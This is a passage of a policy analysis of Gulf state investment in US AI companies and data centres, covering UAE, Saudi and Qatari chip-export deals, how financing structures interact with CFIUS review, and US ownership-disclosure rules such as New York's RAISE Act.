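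### The Emirati agreement and its matching pledge

The United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025, set out in the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. The United States agreed to help launch a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus that must meet American security standards. The two governments also agreed to work together to make investment by Emirati funds in the United States more efficient, and to set up a working group within 30 days. The four-paragraph text does not include a number of chips or a sum of money.

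A separate White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), links chips to American data centres. According to the fact sheet, the Emirates committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", in support of an earlier promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The Emirates also agreed to bring their national security rules closer to America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

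The matching pledge has no deadline and doesn't specify how much of a project a fund must pay for before the whole project counts. If a fund supplies 5% of the money for a one-gigawatt campus in Texas, the Emirates could claim to have matched either one gigawatt or fifty megawatts.

Outsiders can't check the results either. The Emirati ambassador said in October 2026 that the $1.4 trillion plan was ahead of its first-year targets, but did not publish the targets or an itemised total, according to EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead of First-Year Targets* (2026). In one public project, Core42, G42's cloud business, is expanding a New York site from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, as EnterpriseAM reports. Those sites total 80 megawatts, compared with 1,000 in the first phase in Abu Dhabi. Emirati funds also share in far larger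 American projects, such as the purchase of Aligned Data Centers, so the true total of Emirati-backed capacity in America must be much higher.

The framework does not change CFIUS's legal duties, including its duty to analyse the risk of each deal, and the promise of a more efficient process does not exempt Emirati funds from filing. The Known Investor Program is the most obvious way to keep that promise, but Treasury has not said whether any Emirati fund is in the pilot.

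The working group first met in April 2026, eleven months after the agreement, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Its remit includes the Emirates' own rules on foreign investment. UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership* lists investment screening and export controls among the measures "needed to unlock advanced AI chip exports to the UAE". The United States is therefore using chip exports to influence which investors a partner country admits, including investors in the companies that will run the chips.

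### The conditions on G42

Unlike the framework, the export approvals have legal force. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but doesn't list them. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that BIS, the department's export-control bureau, said it would monitor compliance.

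At the time, Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, urged the government to write the security standards into law. New Lines Institute (2026) complained of a lack of long-term certainty about chips, investment in American data centres and rules against diversion. The first chips had arrived by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

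BIS then changed its regulations. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in force since 10 July 2026, added the Emirates to Country Group A:5, a category of close partners. This change alone would have ended the licence requirement that BIS was enforcing for advanced AI chips throughout the country, but BIS kept the requirement and exempted a list of approved recipients: Emirati government agencies, G42 and Core42, and eight American companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Amazon.

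The exemption for government agencies doesn't extend to state-owned companies, so a state fund would need its own approval. MGX is not on the list, though BIS says it intends to review licence applications involving MGX favourably. A company can apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

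G42 and every other end user of the chips must be on the approved list, so G42 can't pass the hardware to an unlisted Emirati company without a licence. Separate bans on dangerous uses and users still apply. BIS also has an export control officer in the Emirates to watch for diversion. The rule contains no standards for guarding the server halls or checking who rents computing power there. If Commerce imposed such standards in the November approvals, it has not published them.

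Approval for G42 and Core42 also expires on 6 April 2027. The explanatory part of the rule says that the two will need to apply again unless they "become U.S. companies" by then. Nobody has defined the phrase. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that it could mean moving the headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing the shareholders. The regulation itself doesn't mention American status and says only that the approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so G42 would apparently need BIS to act even if it moved its headquarters to the United States.

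Even if export rules treated G42 as an American company, its position with CFIUS would not necessarily change. CFIUS looks at who controls an investor, so G42 with the same Emirati owners would still count as foreign when it bought stakes in companies like Cerebras.

Park says that G42 has already divested from Huawei, a concession the rule doesn't mention. She also notes that the Emirati authorities have no blanket American approval for all their companies, and she expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status rather than restructure to get that approval. The main political threat to that status may come from Congress. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million deal. Before the November midterm elections, Democratic lawmakers asked whether the purchase had influenced chip approvals and promised to investigate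 if they won control. BIS issued the July rule without public consultation, and a future administration could amend it in the same way.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia made its promise in the same month as the Emirates. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) announces $600 billion of Saudi investment in the United States. The evidence of a direct exchange for chips is weaker than in the Emirati case. The fact sheet presents the money as support for energy, defence, technology and minerals. Humain's approval came six months later, around the time Saudi Arabia and the United States signed an agreement on AI. The approval depends on security requirements and has no published investment target.

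Humain has also gained less than G42. The United States can revoke its licence for a particular product or user, and the July rule does not give Saudi Arabia a standing similar to the UAE's. Park attributes the gap partly to defence ties and partly to enforcement, since Washington may find Emirati compliance easier to verify. She doubts that links to China explain it, because both countries have been criticised in Congress for them. Huawei Cloud has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

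In a deal announced on 23 November 2026, the United States cleared exports of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar, far more than in either of the first approvals. Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres in Qatar and the rest to the state-owned company QAI, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Even QAI's share is nearly three times what G42 or Humain received in 2025. The split leaves most of the hardware with owners directly subject to American law, which reduces the risk that a foreign owner will rent it to Chinese customers.

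Qatar and the United States also signed an AI partnership that encourages "reciprocal investments", according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*, but the published accounts give no sums or dates. On 15 November Qatar, the Emirates and several other countries had signed the San Francisco Declaration, which treats the "acquisition by hostile actors" of sensitive AI technology as a shared threat. The National describes the declaration as a common understanding of what needs protecting. Each government would still have to use its own investment law to stop a purchase.

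## How financings limit the rights of foreign backers

An Emirati fund's contract with an AI company, not an agreement between governments, determines what the fund may see or veto inside the company. CFIUS's power over small stakes depends on the investor's rights, so a company can take billions of dollars from a foreign state without a review if it leaves the sensitive rights out of the contract.

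This is lawful as long as the investor actually gives up those rights. CFIUS can also review any deal structured to evade the law. In an example from the Treasury's regulations, reprinted on CustomsMobile, a foreign company gives money to a US citizen, who buys an American business for it under an informal arrangement. CFIUS can review the deal even though the shares are in an American's name, because the foreign company still has power over the business.

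### Shares without votes

Companies sell non-voting shares to keep an investor from gaining control, since power over budgets and managers usually comes from votes. The shares can also remove a duty to file, because the 25% threshold for state-owned investors is based on votes. A Gulf fund could buy a third of a developer in non-voting shares and stay below it.

A small stake in a TID business can fall under CFIUS's jurisdiction even if the shares are non-voting, because the test depends on other rights, such as a board observer's seat. G42's switch to non-voting shares in Cerebras would therefore have ended CFIUS's jurisdiction only if G42 had none of those rights, or if Cerebras was not a TID business.

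According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, strategic partners hold most of Anthropic's Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one. These shares generally become ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a foreign fund that bought a block of them from a technology company would normally get the votes.

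Those votes would bring little power. The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board. Class A holders together have the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Even a state fund that bought half of the Class A shares would have 24.95% of the votes, just under the filing threshold. The structure limits American shareholders as much as foreign ones, and Anthropic presents it as a way to balance profit against its public mission.

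Under CFIUS's definitions, anyone entitled to at least half of a company's profits is its parent, even if they have no votes, so the ownership charts in a filing must show them.

### No seat and no technical briefings

The safest contract for a small stake in a TID business gives the investor its shares and little else. The company can still send the investor its accounts, because information about financial performance doesn't count as technical information. A developer can therefore report its revenue, losses and cloud bill.

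Under the regulations, an investor can have a say in sensitive decisions without a board seat or a veto. A right to give input, to be consulted, or to advise on appointing the officers who make those decisions is enough, even if the investor never uses it. If a developer that holds health data on millions of Americans promised in a side letter to consult its largest foreign backer before changing its data policy, that promise alone would make the backer's stake reviewable.

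An investor can also regain rights that it gave up at signing. In another Treasury example, a foreign company holds 10% of an American business but does not control it, and the business later lets it appoint the chief executive and the chief technical officer. CFIUS can review that change even though the investor has bought no new shares. A start-up that is short of cash may be tempted to grant such rights instead of accepting a lower share price.

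Under CustomsMobile's *§ 800.243*, the exemption for passive holdings of 10% or less also requires that the investor neither have nor later develop any purpose other than passive investment. Many state-backed AI investors have another purpose, since they also want chips, data centres or models for their own countries.

In February 2026, for example, the Saudi company Humain announced that it had put $3 billion into xAI and become "a significant minority shareholder", according to Semafor's *Saudi's HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). The two companies also planned to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia and to use xAI's Grok chatbot there. CFIUS can't review those commercial plans by themselves, but the plans make it hard to call the stake purely passive. Even without the passive exemption, CFIUS could review the stake only if it gave Humain control or one of the sensitive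 rights, and Semafor reports neither.

xAI then merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Humain's holding became SpaceX shares. Press reports valued the merged company at about $1.25 trillion, which would make $3 billion roughly a quarter of one per cent. The conversion diluted Humain's influence but moved its money into a more sensitive business. Rockets are on the American munitions list, so SpaceX is a TID business whatever Grok's status. If the new shares had come with an observer's seat or technical briefings, the parties would very probably have had to file before closing, because SpaceX would need a licence to export rocket technology to Saudi Arabia.

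The Gulf and Singaporean investors in the two largest independent developers have disclosed even less about their rights. GIC led Anthropic's $30 billion round with Coatue and co-led its $65 billion round in May, according to ABC Money's *Anthropic IPO Filing Edges Closer as $965bn AI Giant Submits S-1 Draft* (2026). MGX took part in both rounds and made a large investment in OpenAI in 2025 at a $300 billion valuation, according to The National's *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* (2026). A co-leader usually helps negotiate the price and terms but does not automatically get a board seat. Private investors' contracts also commonly end special information and board rights when a company lists, so Anthropic's listing may have done more than any CFIUS condition to give its foreign backers the same rights as other shareholders.

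### A place in a fund that Americans run

A state investor can also become a limited partner in a fund with an American manager. The aim is to keep the fund from counting as a foreign investor and to use the rule for investment funds to keep the partner's indirect stake outside review. The purchase of Aligned Data Centers combined passive and active partners in a single deal.

On 21 July 2026 a consortium of the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and Global Infrastructure Partners, which belongs to the American asset manager BlackRock, bought all the equity in Aligned Data Centers, which has 51 campuses in the United States and Latin America. The deal valued Aligned at about $40 billion including debt, and the buyers committed another $5 billion for expansion (Aligned Data Centers, 2026). The parties had expected to close in the first half of the year, "subject to regulatory approvals"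 (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025).

The closing announcement doesn't specify what those approvals were or how the buyers split the equity. The approvals may have included CFIUS clearance and competition clearances in several countries. CFIUS keeps its filings confidential, so the lack of a public record isn't evidence that the parties didn't file.

Aligned's chief executive and managers stayed, and the announcement promises the company "operational independence", but that wouldn't keep the deal out of review. Under *§ 800.301* (CustomsMobile), CFIUS can review a foreign takeover even if the buyer plans to keep all the American directors, because the buyer could replace them. The important question is what vetoes MGX has over Aligned's budgets and large contracts. A named buyer in a deal of this size would usually have some.

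MGX is an active partner in AIP. It founded AIP with BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners, Microsoft and Nvidia, and its chief executive is also AIP's vice chairman, according to The National (2025). MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the Emirates' national security adviser, and CFIUS would weigh this government link when assessing the threat.

The Kuwait Investment Authority and Singapore's Temasek joined as AIP's anchor investors, a position that fits the rule for limited partners better. But according to Milbank (2026), Kuwait's infrastructure arm, Wren House, had its own lawyers on the purchase, including a national-security partner. This suggests that Wren House negotiated some of its own terms. It doesn't show that anyone filed for review, since such lawyers also advise clients on how to stay outside it.

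Limited partners often sit on a committee that can waive conflicts of interest. Microsoft helped found AIP and might rent space from Aligned, which could easily create such a conflict. Under eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, waiving a conflict doesn't normally count as control, but CFIUS can treat it as control in "extraordinary circumstances". A committee of foreign states that regularly refused waivers could in effect choose Aligned's tenants.

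A fund run by foreigners doesn't escape CFIUS review by being based in the United States. The law firm Skadden (2018) notes that CFIUS disregarded the American headquarters of "captive" funds under foreign owners even before Congress widened the committee's powers in 2018. Who manages a fund matters more than where its money comes from. MGX has raised $49 billion from investors around the world for its first fund. Even if Americans had supplied most of that money, the fund would still be a foreign person as long as an Abu Dhabi manager controlled it.

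### Investors who act together

Splitting a stake among several investors can keep each of them below the level of control. The eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* gives an example in which an American owns half of a company and five unrelated foreigners own a tenth each. The five control the company if they financed the purchase together and vote as a block, even without a written agreement, but none of them has control if they vote independently. Because the shareholdings are the same in both cases, CFIUS needs emails, financing records or a pattern of votes to tell them apart.

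CFIUS also considers whether several investors belong to the same state, including its regional governments. This matters most for Abu Dhabi, where Mubadala is a partner in MGX. Mubadala invested in Aligned in 2023 (The National, 2023), three years before MGX helped buy the whole company. The 2026 buyers acquired all the equity, so they presumably bought Mubadala out. If Mubadala had kept its shares, CFIUS could have considered the two stakes together. It could do the same for an Abu Dhabi fund and a Dubai fund, because both emirates are part of the UAE.

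The regulations list common state ownership as a factor to weigh, but they don't tell CFIUS to add the investors' percentages together automatically. Two funds owned by one state may compete with each other. An investor arguing this would need evidence of separate management, and the argument would be hard to make if the same officials sat on both boards.

### Loans instead of shares

CFIUS does not review a foreign fund's loan to an AI company unless the loan has features of ownership or the fund is about to take over the company because of a default. A lender that wants to keep its claim without gaining control can agree in advance that Americans will manage the company after a default, and CFIUS takes this into account if the lender makes loans in the ordinary course of business. A foreign bank in a syndicate can also avoid review by taking no lead role and accepting contract terms that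 deny it control and the sensitive rights.

The lender's collateral also matters. Apollo and Blackstone, two American investment firms, are arranging about $36 billion of debt so that Anthropic can buy Google's AI chips, according to ABC Money, though neither the lenders nor Anthropic had confirmed it. If a foreign fund lent on similar terms, with only the chips as security, and then seized them, CFIUS would probably have no power over the seizure because the fund would own machines and not a business. Export controls would still restrict where the fund could ship the chips.

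By contrast, if a borrower defaults on a loan secured on a whole campus, the lender may get the staff, power contract and tenants along with the buildings, which together make up a business. CFIUS may also be able to review the transfer of the land, but only near ports, bases and other listed sites. In an example in FindLaw's *§ 31.802.303 Lending transactions*, a borrower defaults on a loan secured by a building, and CFIUS can review the transfer because the foreign lender would get ownership and at least three property rights, such as the rights to enter and to keep others out.

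CFIUS can review a foreign purchase of a company even if the company is bankrupt. In one of Treasury's examples, it can review the purchase of an arms maker that stopped work a year ago, because the plant still functions and some key former employees would return. The same would be true of a failed data-centre operator with idle halls and a current customer list. A review can therefore delay a sale when a foreign buyer may be offering the best price, which could cost the other creditors money.

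### Owning the building but not the computers

A company can also divide a campus in two. A foreign investor owns the land, halls and cooling equipment through one company and collects rent, while an American operator owns the servers and deals with the customers. The division has two legal purposes. An empty building is not a US business, so buying one is outside CFIUS's ordinary powers. If the property company neither holds nor collects personal data, it can't be a TID business on the basis of such data.

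In Treasury's example, a foreign company that buys an empty warehouse does not acquire a business, but it does if it also takes over the staff, customer list, equipment and stock-control software. A data-centre landlord rarely buys only the building. If the purchase includes the engineers who run the cooling and the leases whose rent repays the lenders, it looks much more like the purchase of a business. CFIUS could then review the deal if it gave the foreign landlord control, even if the landlord could not read any data.

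The lease may also undo the division, for example by letting the landlord inspect the halls, approve new tenants, or take over the servers if the operator stops paying. A right to approve tenants is power over significant contracts, which counts towards control of the operator. A lawyer checking the structure would have to read the lease as closely as the shareholders' agreement.

Even a well-drafted lease leaves the landlord physically in charge of the site. The landlord can shut off the cooling, and its contractors may walk past the racks every day. Separating the companies removes a legal category and perhaps most of the influence over business decisions, but a hostile landlord could still damage the computing inside. The operator has to rely on locks, cameras and its own guards to protect against that.

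### Developers that choose their own backers

Companies can refuse money that the law would let them take. Anthropic faced this choice in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake of about 8% in the company. In March, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national-security grounds and that its founders had the right to object to a purchaser. They didn't object to the largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment, which belongs to the Emirati fund Mubadala and bought about $500 million of the shares.

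According to CNBC, the shares carried no voting rights. A passive Saudi purchase would probably have fallen outside CFIUS's powers, so Anthropic was applying a stricter standard than the law's. It did not publish that standard, and it's hard to say what general rule would exclude Saudi Arabia and admit Abu Dhabi, since both are monarchies whose state funds serve national strategies.

In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a message to staff in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He argued mainly that the region had well over $100 billion to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it. Rivals were already taking Gulf money, and Anthropic had failed to persuade the industry to hold back collectively.

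Amodei distinguished between a purely financial investment and control over the supply of AI. He still opposed building very large training clusters in the Gulf, because an authoritarian government could use them for military power or as leverage over democracies. He thought selling shares without a commitment to build such clusters was less dangerous, though he admitted that it would enrich people he would rather not enrich. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

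Amodei was accused of hypocrisy, as he had expected. Futurism, a technology news site, presented the message as an "ethical" company deciding that it was acceptable to benefit dictators. The accusation is partly fair, because Amodei had argued publicly that democracies should keep the lead in AI over authoritarian states. But it leaves out his distinction between sharing in profits and hosting the machines, which is close to the one CFIUS draws between passive and active investors.

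Amodei raised a more serious objection in the message. He worried that a backer's implied promise to invest in the next round would give that backer soft power, and that the largest sums might not be available without concessions. He planned to take what money Anthropic could get without them and refuse if investors asked for more. No share class or waived board seat removes this leverage, because it comes from the company's need for the next payment, so the plan depends on Anthropic being able to turn the money down.

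Anthropic went ahead, and Qatar's state fund joined its $13 billion round in September 2025. MGX invested in both of the large rounds that followed. The public record since then is consistent with the limit Amodei set. The computing agreements Anthropic cited in May 2026 were with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX, none of them Gulf companies. Outsiders can't tell whether any backer has asked for concessions.

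Anthropic's control over its own shareholders also does not extend to the shareholders of its suppliers. Through Humain, Saudi Arabia now has a small stake in SpaceX, one of the companies that supply Anthropic with computing power.

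## Ownership disclosure outside investment review

CFIUS is not allowed to publish what investors tell it about themselves, and many backers of AI companies do not have to file. Several other American rules make companies name their owners without requiring government approval of those owners. The newest is a New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Older rules apply to companies going public, contractors that handle classified information, and some foreign buyers of advanced chips.

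### New York's list of owners

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is mainly a safety law. It requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, and the larger ones to publish safety plans as well. Section 1428 of the General Business Law adds a duty to disclose ownership. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file.

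The full act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company based elsewhere is covered if its model runs in New York. A data-centre owner that trains no models is not covered, even if frontier models run on its site.

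Under the ownership rule, a privately held developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer has to name only current owners of 50% or more.

Anthropic doesn't have to name FTX, which owned about 8% of the company until 2024, because it went public six weeks before the law takes effect. If it had stayed private, it would have had to name FTX in its first statement.

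A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially. It must also pay a share of the running costs of the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), the unit of the state's Department of Financial Services that administers the act.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Developers must set up access, confirm that the person filing may act for the company, and submit their disclosures by 1 January (National Law Review, 2026). Companies disclose their owners, all the names they do business under, the addresses of their headquarters and New York offices, and three contacts for officials.

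### Who would appear on it

At OpenAI, the most important private developer, a stake below the 5% threshold can be worth tens of billions of dollars. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports the valuation from the company's last completed round. At that price, an investor with a 4.9% stake, worth $41.7 billion, would not appear on the list. OpenAI is now trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make a 4.9% stake worth about $61 billion.

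At least one foreign investor is well above the threshold. SoftBank, the Japanese group, owned about 11% of OpenAI in December 2025, and Microsoft owned 27.5% (SiliconANGLE, 2025). SoftBank then committed another $30 billion, to be paid in three instalments ending on 1 October 2026 (SoftBank, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*). Allowing for the new shares that other investors bought, SoftBank should now own about 13%.

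The Gulf and Singaporean state funds are much less likely to appear. MGX and Singapore's Temasek both joined the March round, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round*, but neither has disclosed the size of its stake. Buying 5% at the March price would have taken most of the $49 billion MGX raised for its first fund. MGX bought some of its shares earlier at lower prices, so it could own more than the same money would buy at the March price, but 5% still seems unlikely.

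Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The first $15 billion buys about 1.8% at the March valuation, and the full amount would buy about 5.9%. If OpenAI reaches the milestone while still private, it would have to add Amazon to its statement. If it goes public first, the 50% threshold would apply, so Amazon would stay off the statement and SoftBank and Microsoft would no longer appear on it.

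The act leaves some important terms undefined, including "beneficially own" and "interest". Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a company that has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic has to name that company if "interest" means votes, but may have nobody to name if it means a share of the profits.

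It's also unclear which threshold applies to a private subsidiary of a listed parent, such as Alphabet's Google. Section 1428 applies the 5% rule if either the developer or its ultimate parent is private, and the 50% rule if the parent is listed, so Google meets both conditions. Google would presumably name Alphabet under either rule, but the 5% rule might also require it to name Alphabet's largest shareholders.

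The act's definition of a "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert, so two funds with 3% each that had agreed to vote together could pass the threshold. A developer would need to know about the agreement to report it. The definition ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so it may not cover foreign ministries and central banks that own shares directly. This matters most for past owners, because developers must list current owners that are "persons or entities" but past owners only if they are "persons". A state fund organised as a company counts as a person, but a government agency might not, so an agency that sold its stake last year might be left off the list.

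Section 1428 also doesn't require the developer to give an owner's nationality, its parent companies, or any board seat or veto that comes with the stake. DIGIT could require these details, because a statement must contain "all the information required by the office" and the act lets DIGIT make rules. Otherwise, New York could receive the name of a Luxembourg holding company without learning about any foreign government behind it.

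### What the public will see and what the state can do

DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, but it is unclear whether it must also publish their owners. The law does not directly require it to, and only bars it from publishing the contact details in the statements. That restriction would be unnecessary if the list contained only company names, which suggests that lawmakers expected DIGIT to publish more.

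If DIGIT publishes only the names of the developers, a journalist could still request the ownership statements under New York's public-records law. The act exempts reports on safety incidents and on the risks of using models internally from such requests, but has no such exemption for ownership statements. A company could try to rely on the public-records law's general exceptions for trade secrets and commercial information.

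A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a fine of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any fees it owes. A full year of fines would total $365,000, a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size. The attorney general can separately seek penalties from a large developer that fails to transmit a document the act requires, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The ownership statement is arguably one of those documents.

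The ban on operating without a current statement would be a far stronger sanction, but it's unclear how the state would use it. The Paypers (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that don't register. Section 1428 also doesn't let the state reject an owner, order a sale or limit what an investor may see. New York officials who are worried about an owner can tell the federal government, which has those powers.

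### What a stock-market listing reveals

For listed companies, federal securities rules set a much lower disclosure threshold than New York's. A company that sells shares to the public must name every holder of more than 5% of any class of its voting shares. Once the company is listed, an investor that passes 5% must file its own public report giving its citizenship or place of incorporation. An investor that wants to influence the company must also disclose why it bought the shares and where the money came from.

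Under these rules, a beneficial owner is whoever has the power to vote or sell the shares, even if someone else receives the profit. The definition also covers shares that the holder can obtain within 60 days. For example, Financial Express reports that the count for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes options, shares in trusts, and 4.6 million shares that charitable funds own but he may vote. A state that invests through a fund with an outside manager may not appear in the disclosures, because the manager has the power to vote and sell the shares.

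Anthropic's filing lists only two large outside shareholders, both American. After the offering, Amazon was to own 14.7% of all the company's shares and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The filing does not identify investors below 5% unless they sell shares in the offering. One of these unnamed investors is Singapore's GIC, which has invested more than $4.5 billion, according to press figures that Asianet Newsable collected.

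Based on the percentages in the filing, Anthropic had about 7.4 billion Class A shares, the class ordinary investors buy, so a 5% holding would be worth around $30 billion at the offering price of $83. GIC's stake is probably far smaller. ICONIQ Capital, an American investor, put in a reported $6 billion, mostly or entirely before GIC's last purchase, and had a stake worth about $17 billion. With a similar gain, GIC's stake would be worth less than $13 billion.

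Planned sales by existing shareholders revealed no foreign investors either, because the founders' planned sales of about 3.4 million shares each account for all 23.6 million.

Non-voting shares create a larger gap, because the 5% rules apply only to voting classes. Anthropic named Amazon and Google although their Class N shares carry no vote. But the 5% rules wouldn't require a company to name a foreign state fund that held a third of its non-voting shares, even though the fund would be entitled to a large part of the company's profits.

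Convertible debt can also make a stake look smaller. Amazon holds notes that would raise its ownership of Anthropic to 23.8% if fully converted, but it has kept a contractual cap on its holding, so the headline figure is 14.7%. Anthropic's prospectus reports both numbers. Foreign lenders can use the same kind of cap, and readers who look only at the headline percentage would underestimate their interest.

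Large investment managers, including foreign ones that deal in the American market, must report their holdings of American listed shares every quarter on Form 13F, even stakes below 5%. Anthropic listed in November, so the first reports that could include it will cover holdings on 31 December and are due in mid-February 2027. These reports are the public's best chance to learn what GIC or a Gulf fund owns, although they cover only shares of the listed class.

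OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, so outsiders depend on its announcements, its investors' disclosures and the press. A prospectus would name SoftBank if it still held more than 5%. An American government stake might be harder to see. Ziady's July article, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, described early discussions about giving the government 5% of the company. A stake of exactly 5% would meet New York's disclosure threshold of "five percent or greater" but not the federal threshold of more than 5%.

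### Companies with classified contracts

The government examines foreign ownership much more closely when a company wants access to classified information. Under 32 CFR Part 117, in force since 2021, the company needs its own clearance, usually called a facility clearance. It can't get one while it is under foreign ownership, control or influence that the government considers unresolved.

The company answers ten questions on Standard Form 328, the *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*. Among other things, it must disclose:

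- foreign holders of 5% or more of any class of its shares;
- whether nominees hold 10% or more of its voting shares without identifying the real owner;
- directors and senior managers who are not American citizens, and any foreign power to appoint them;
- debts to foreign lenders, and agreements with foreign persons;
- whether one foreign customer supplies 5% or more of its revenue, or all foreign customers together supply 30%.

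These questions cover several kinds of influence that other rules miss. The 5% question applies to every class of shares, including non-voting shares. CFIUS can't review the foreign bank's loan in the campus example, but the campus company would have to report the debt if it applied for a clearance. Cerebras would have had to report G42, its main customer, even if G42 had never bought shares.

For most agencies, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency reviews the answers, which it doesn't publish. Foreign ownership doesn't automatically disqualify a company. The agency can accept safeguards that become stricter as the foreign investor's power grows:

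| Foreign investor's position | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|
| Minority stake with no right to a board seat | The board formally resolves to keep the investor away from classified information |
| Right to a board seat but no effective control | A security control agreement, with cleared American directors overseeing security |
| Effective control | A special security agreement, which can limit access to the most sensitive information |
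| Effective control, with the votes handed over | A proxy agreement or voting trust, under which cleared Americans run the company |

The Gulf fund, with 30% of the campus and one board seat, would probably fall in the second row. The company could avoid the process by giving up classified work. A landlord that rents data halls to a cleared contractor doesn't necessarily need a clearance itself, so the government may know a great deal about the tenant's owners but little about the landlord's.

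Congress sought similar disclosure from more of the Pentagon's suppliers in a 2019 law, which told the Defense Department to examine the beneficial owners of companies with contracts above $5 million, even for unclassified work. The law largely exempted commercial products and services, so a developer that sells the military the same model it sells everyone else could fall outside it. The department issued its policy in May 2024, but the policy binds suppliers only through separate procurement rules and contract terms.

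### Chip exports and federal land

Ownership also affects who can import advanced AI chips. Since November 2023, the Commerce Department has required a licence to send them to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the company's data centre is in a friendly country. In May 2025 guidance, the department told sellers to examine a new customer's ownership to find out where its parent companies are based. Because the ownership test covers only parent companies, a Chinese investor's large minority stake would not by itself trigger the licence requirement.

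A foreign data-centre operator can also seek general approval as a "validated end user", which lets it receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The export regulations require an applicant to describe its structure, ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and its relationships with government and military organisations. They set no minimum stake for disclosing an owner. Commerce opened this programme to data centres in October 2024. The January 2025 rule that the Trump administration declined to enforce would have split the programme into two schemes, with eligibility based on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters.

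The large Gulf approvals came through licences and a list of named companies. Commerce has not published the ownership information it required from G42 or Humain, and it keeps licence applications confidential. The government can attach licence conditions that last as long as the chips do. Ownership clearly influenced how the Qatari deal divided the chips.

In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land to developers of AI data centres. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with one that speeds up permits and tells departments to offer suitable land. The new order contains no ownership test, so a bidder's duty to disclose its backers depends on the department's terms for each site. CFIUS can also review foreign bidders' deals for land at or near listed sites.

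### How the rules compare

| Rule | Ownership threshold | Who sees the answer | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 5% if private, 50% if listed | New York officials; perhaps the public | Fine a developer that doesn't file |
| Securities rules, in force | Over 5% of a voting class | Everyone | Punish missing or false disclosure |
| Classified contracts, in force | 5% of any class, plus debts and customers | Security officials | Refuse a clearance or require safeguards |
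| Validated chip buyers, partly unenforced | None stated | Export officials | Refuse or withdraw approval |
| Federal land, since July 2025 | Depends on the site | The department offering the land | Choose another bidder |

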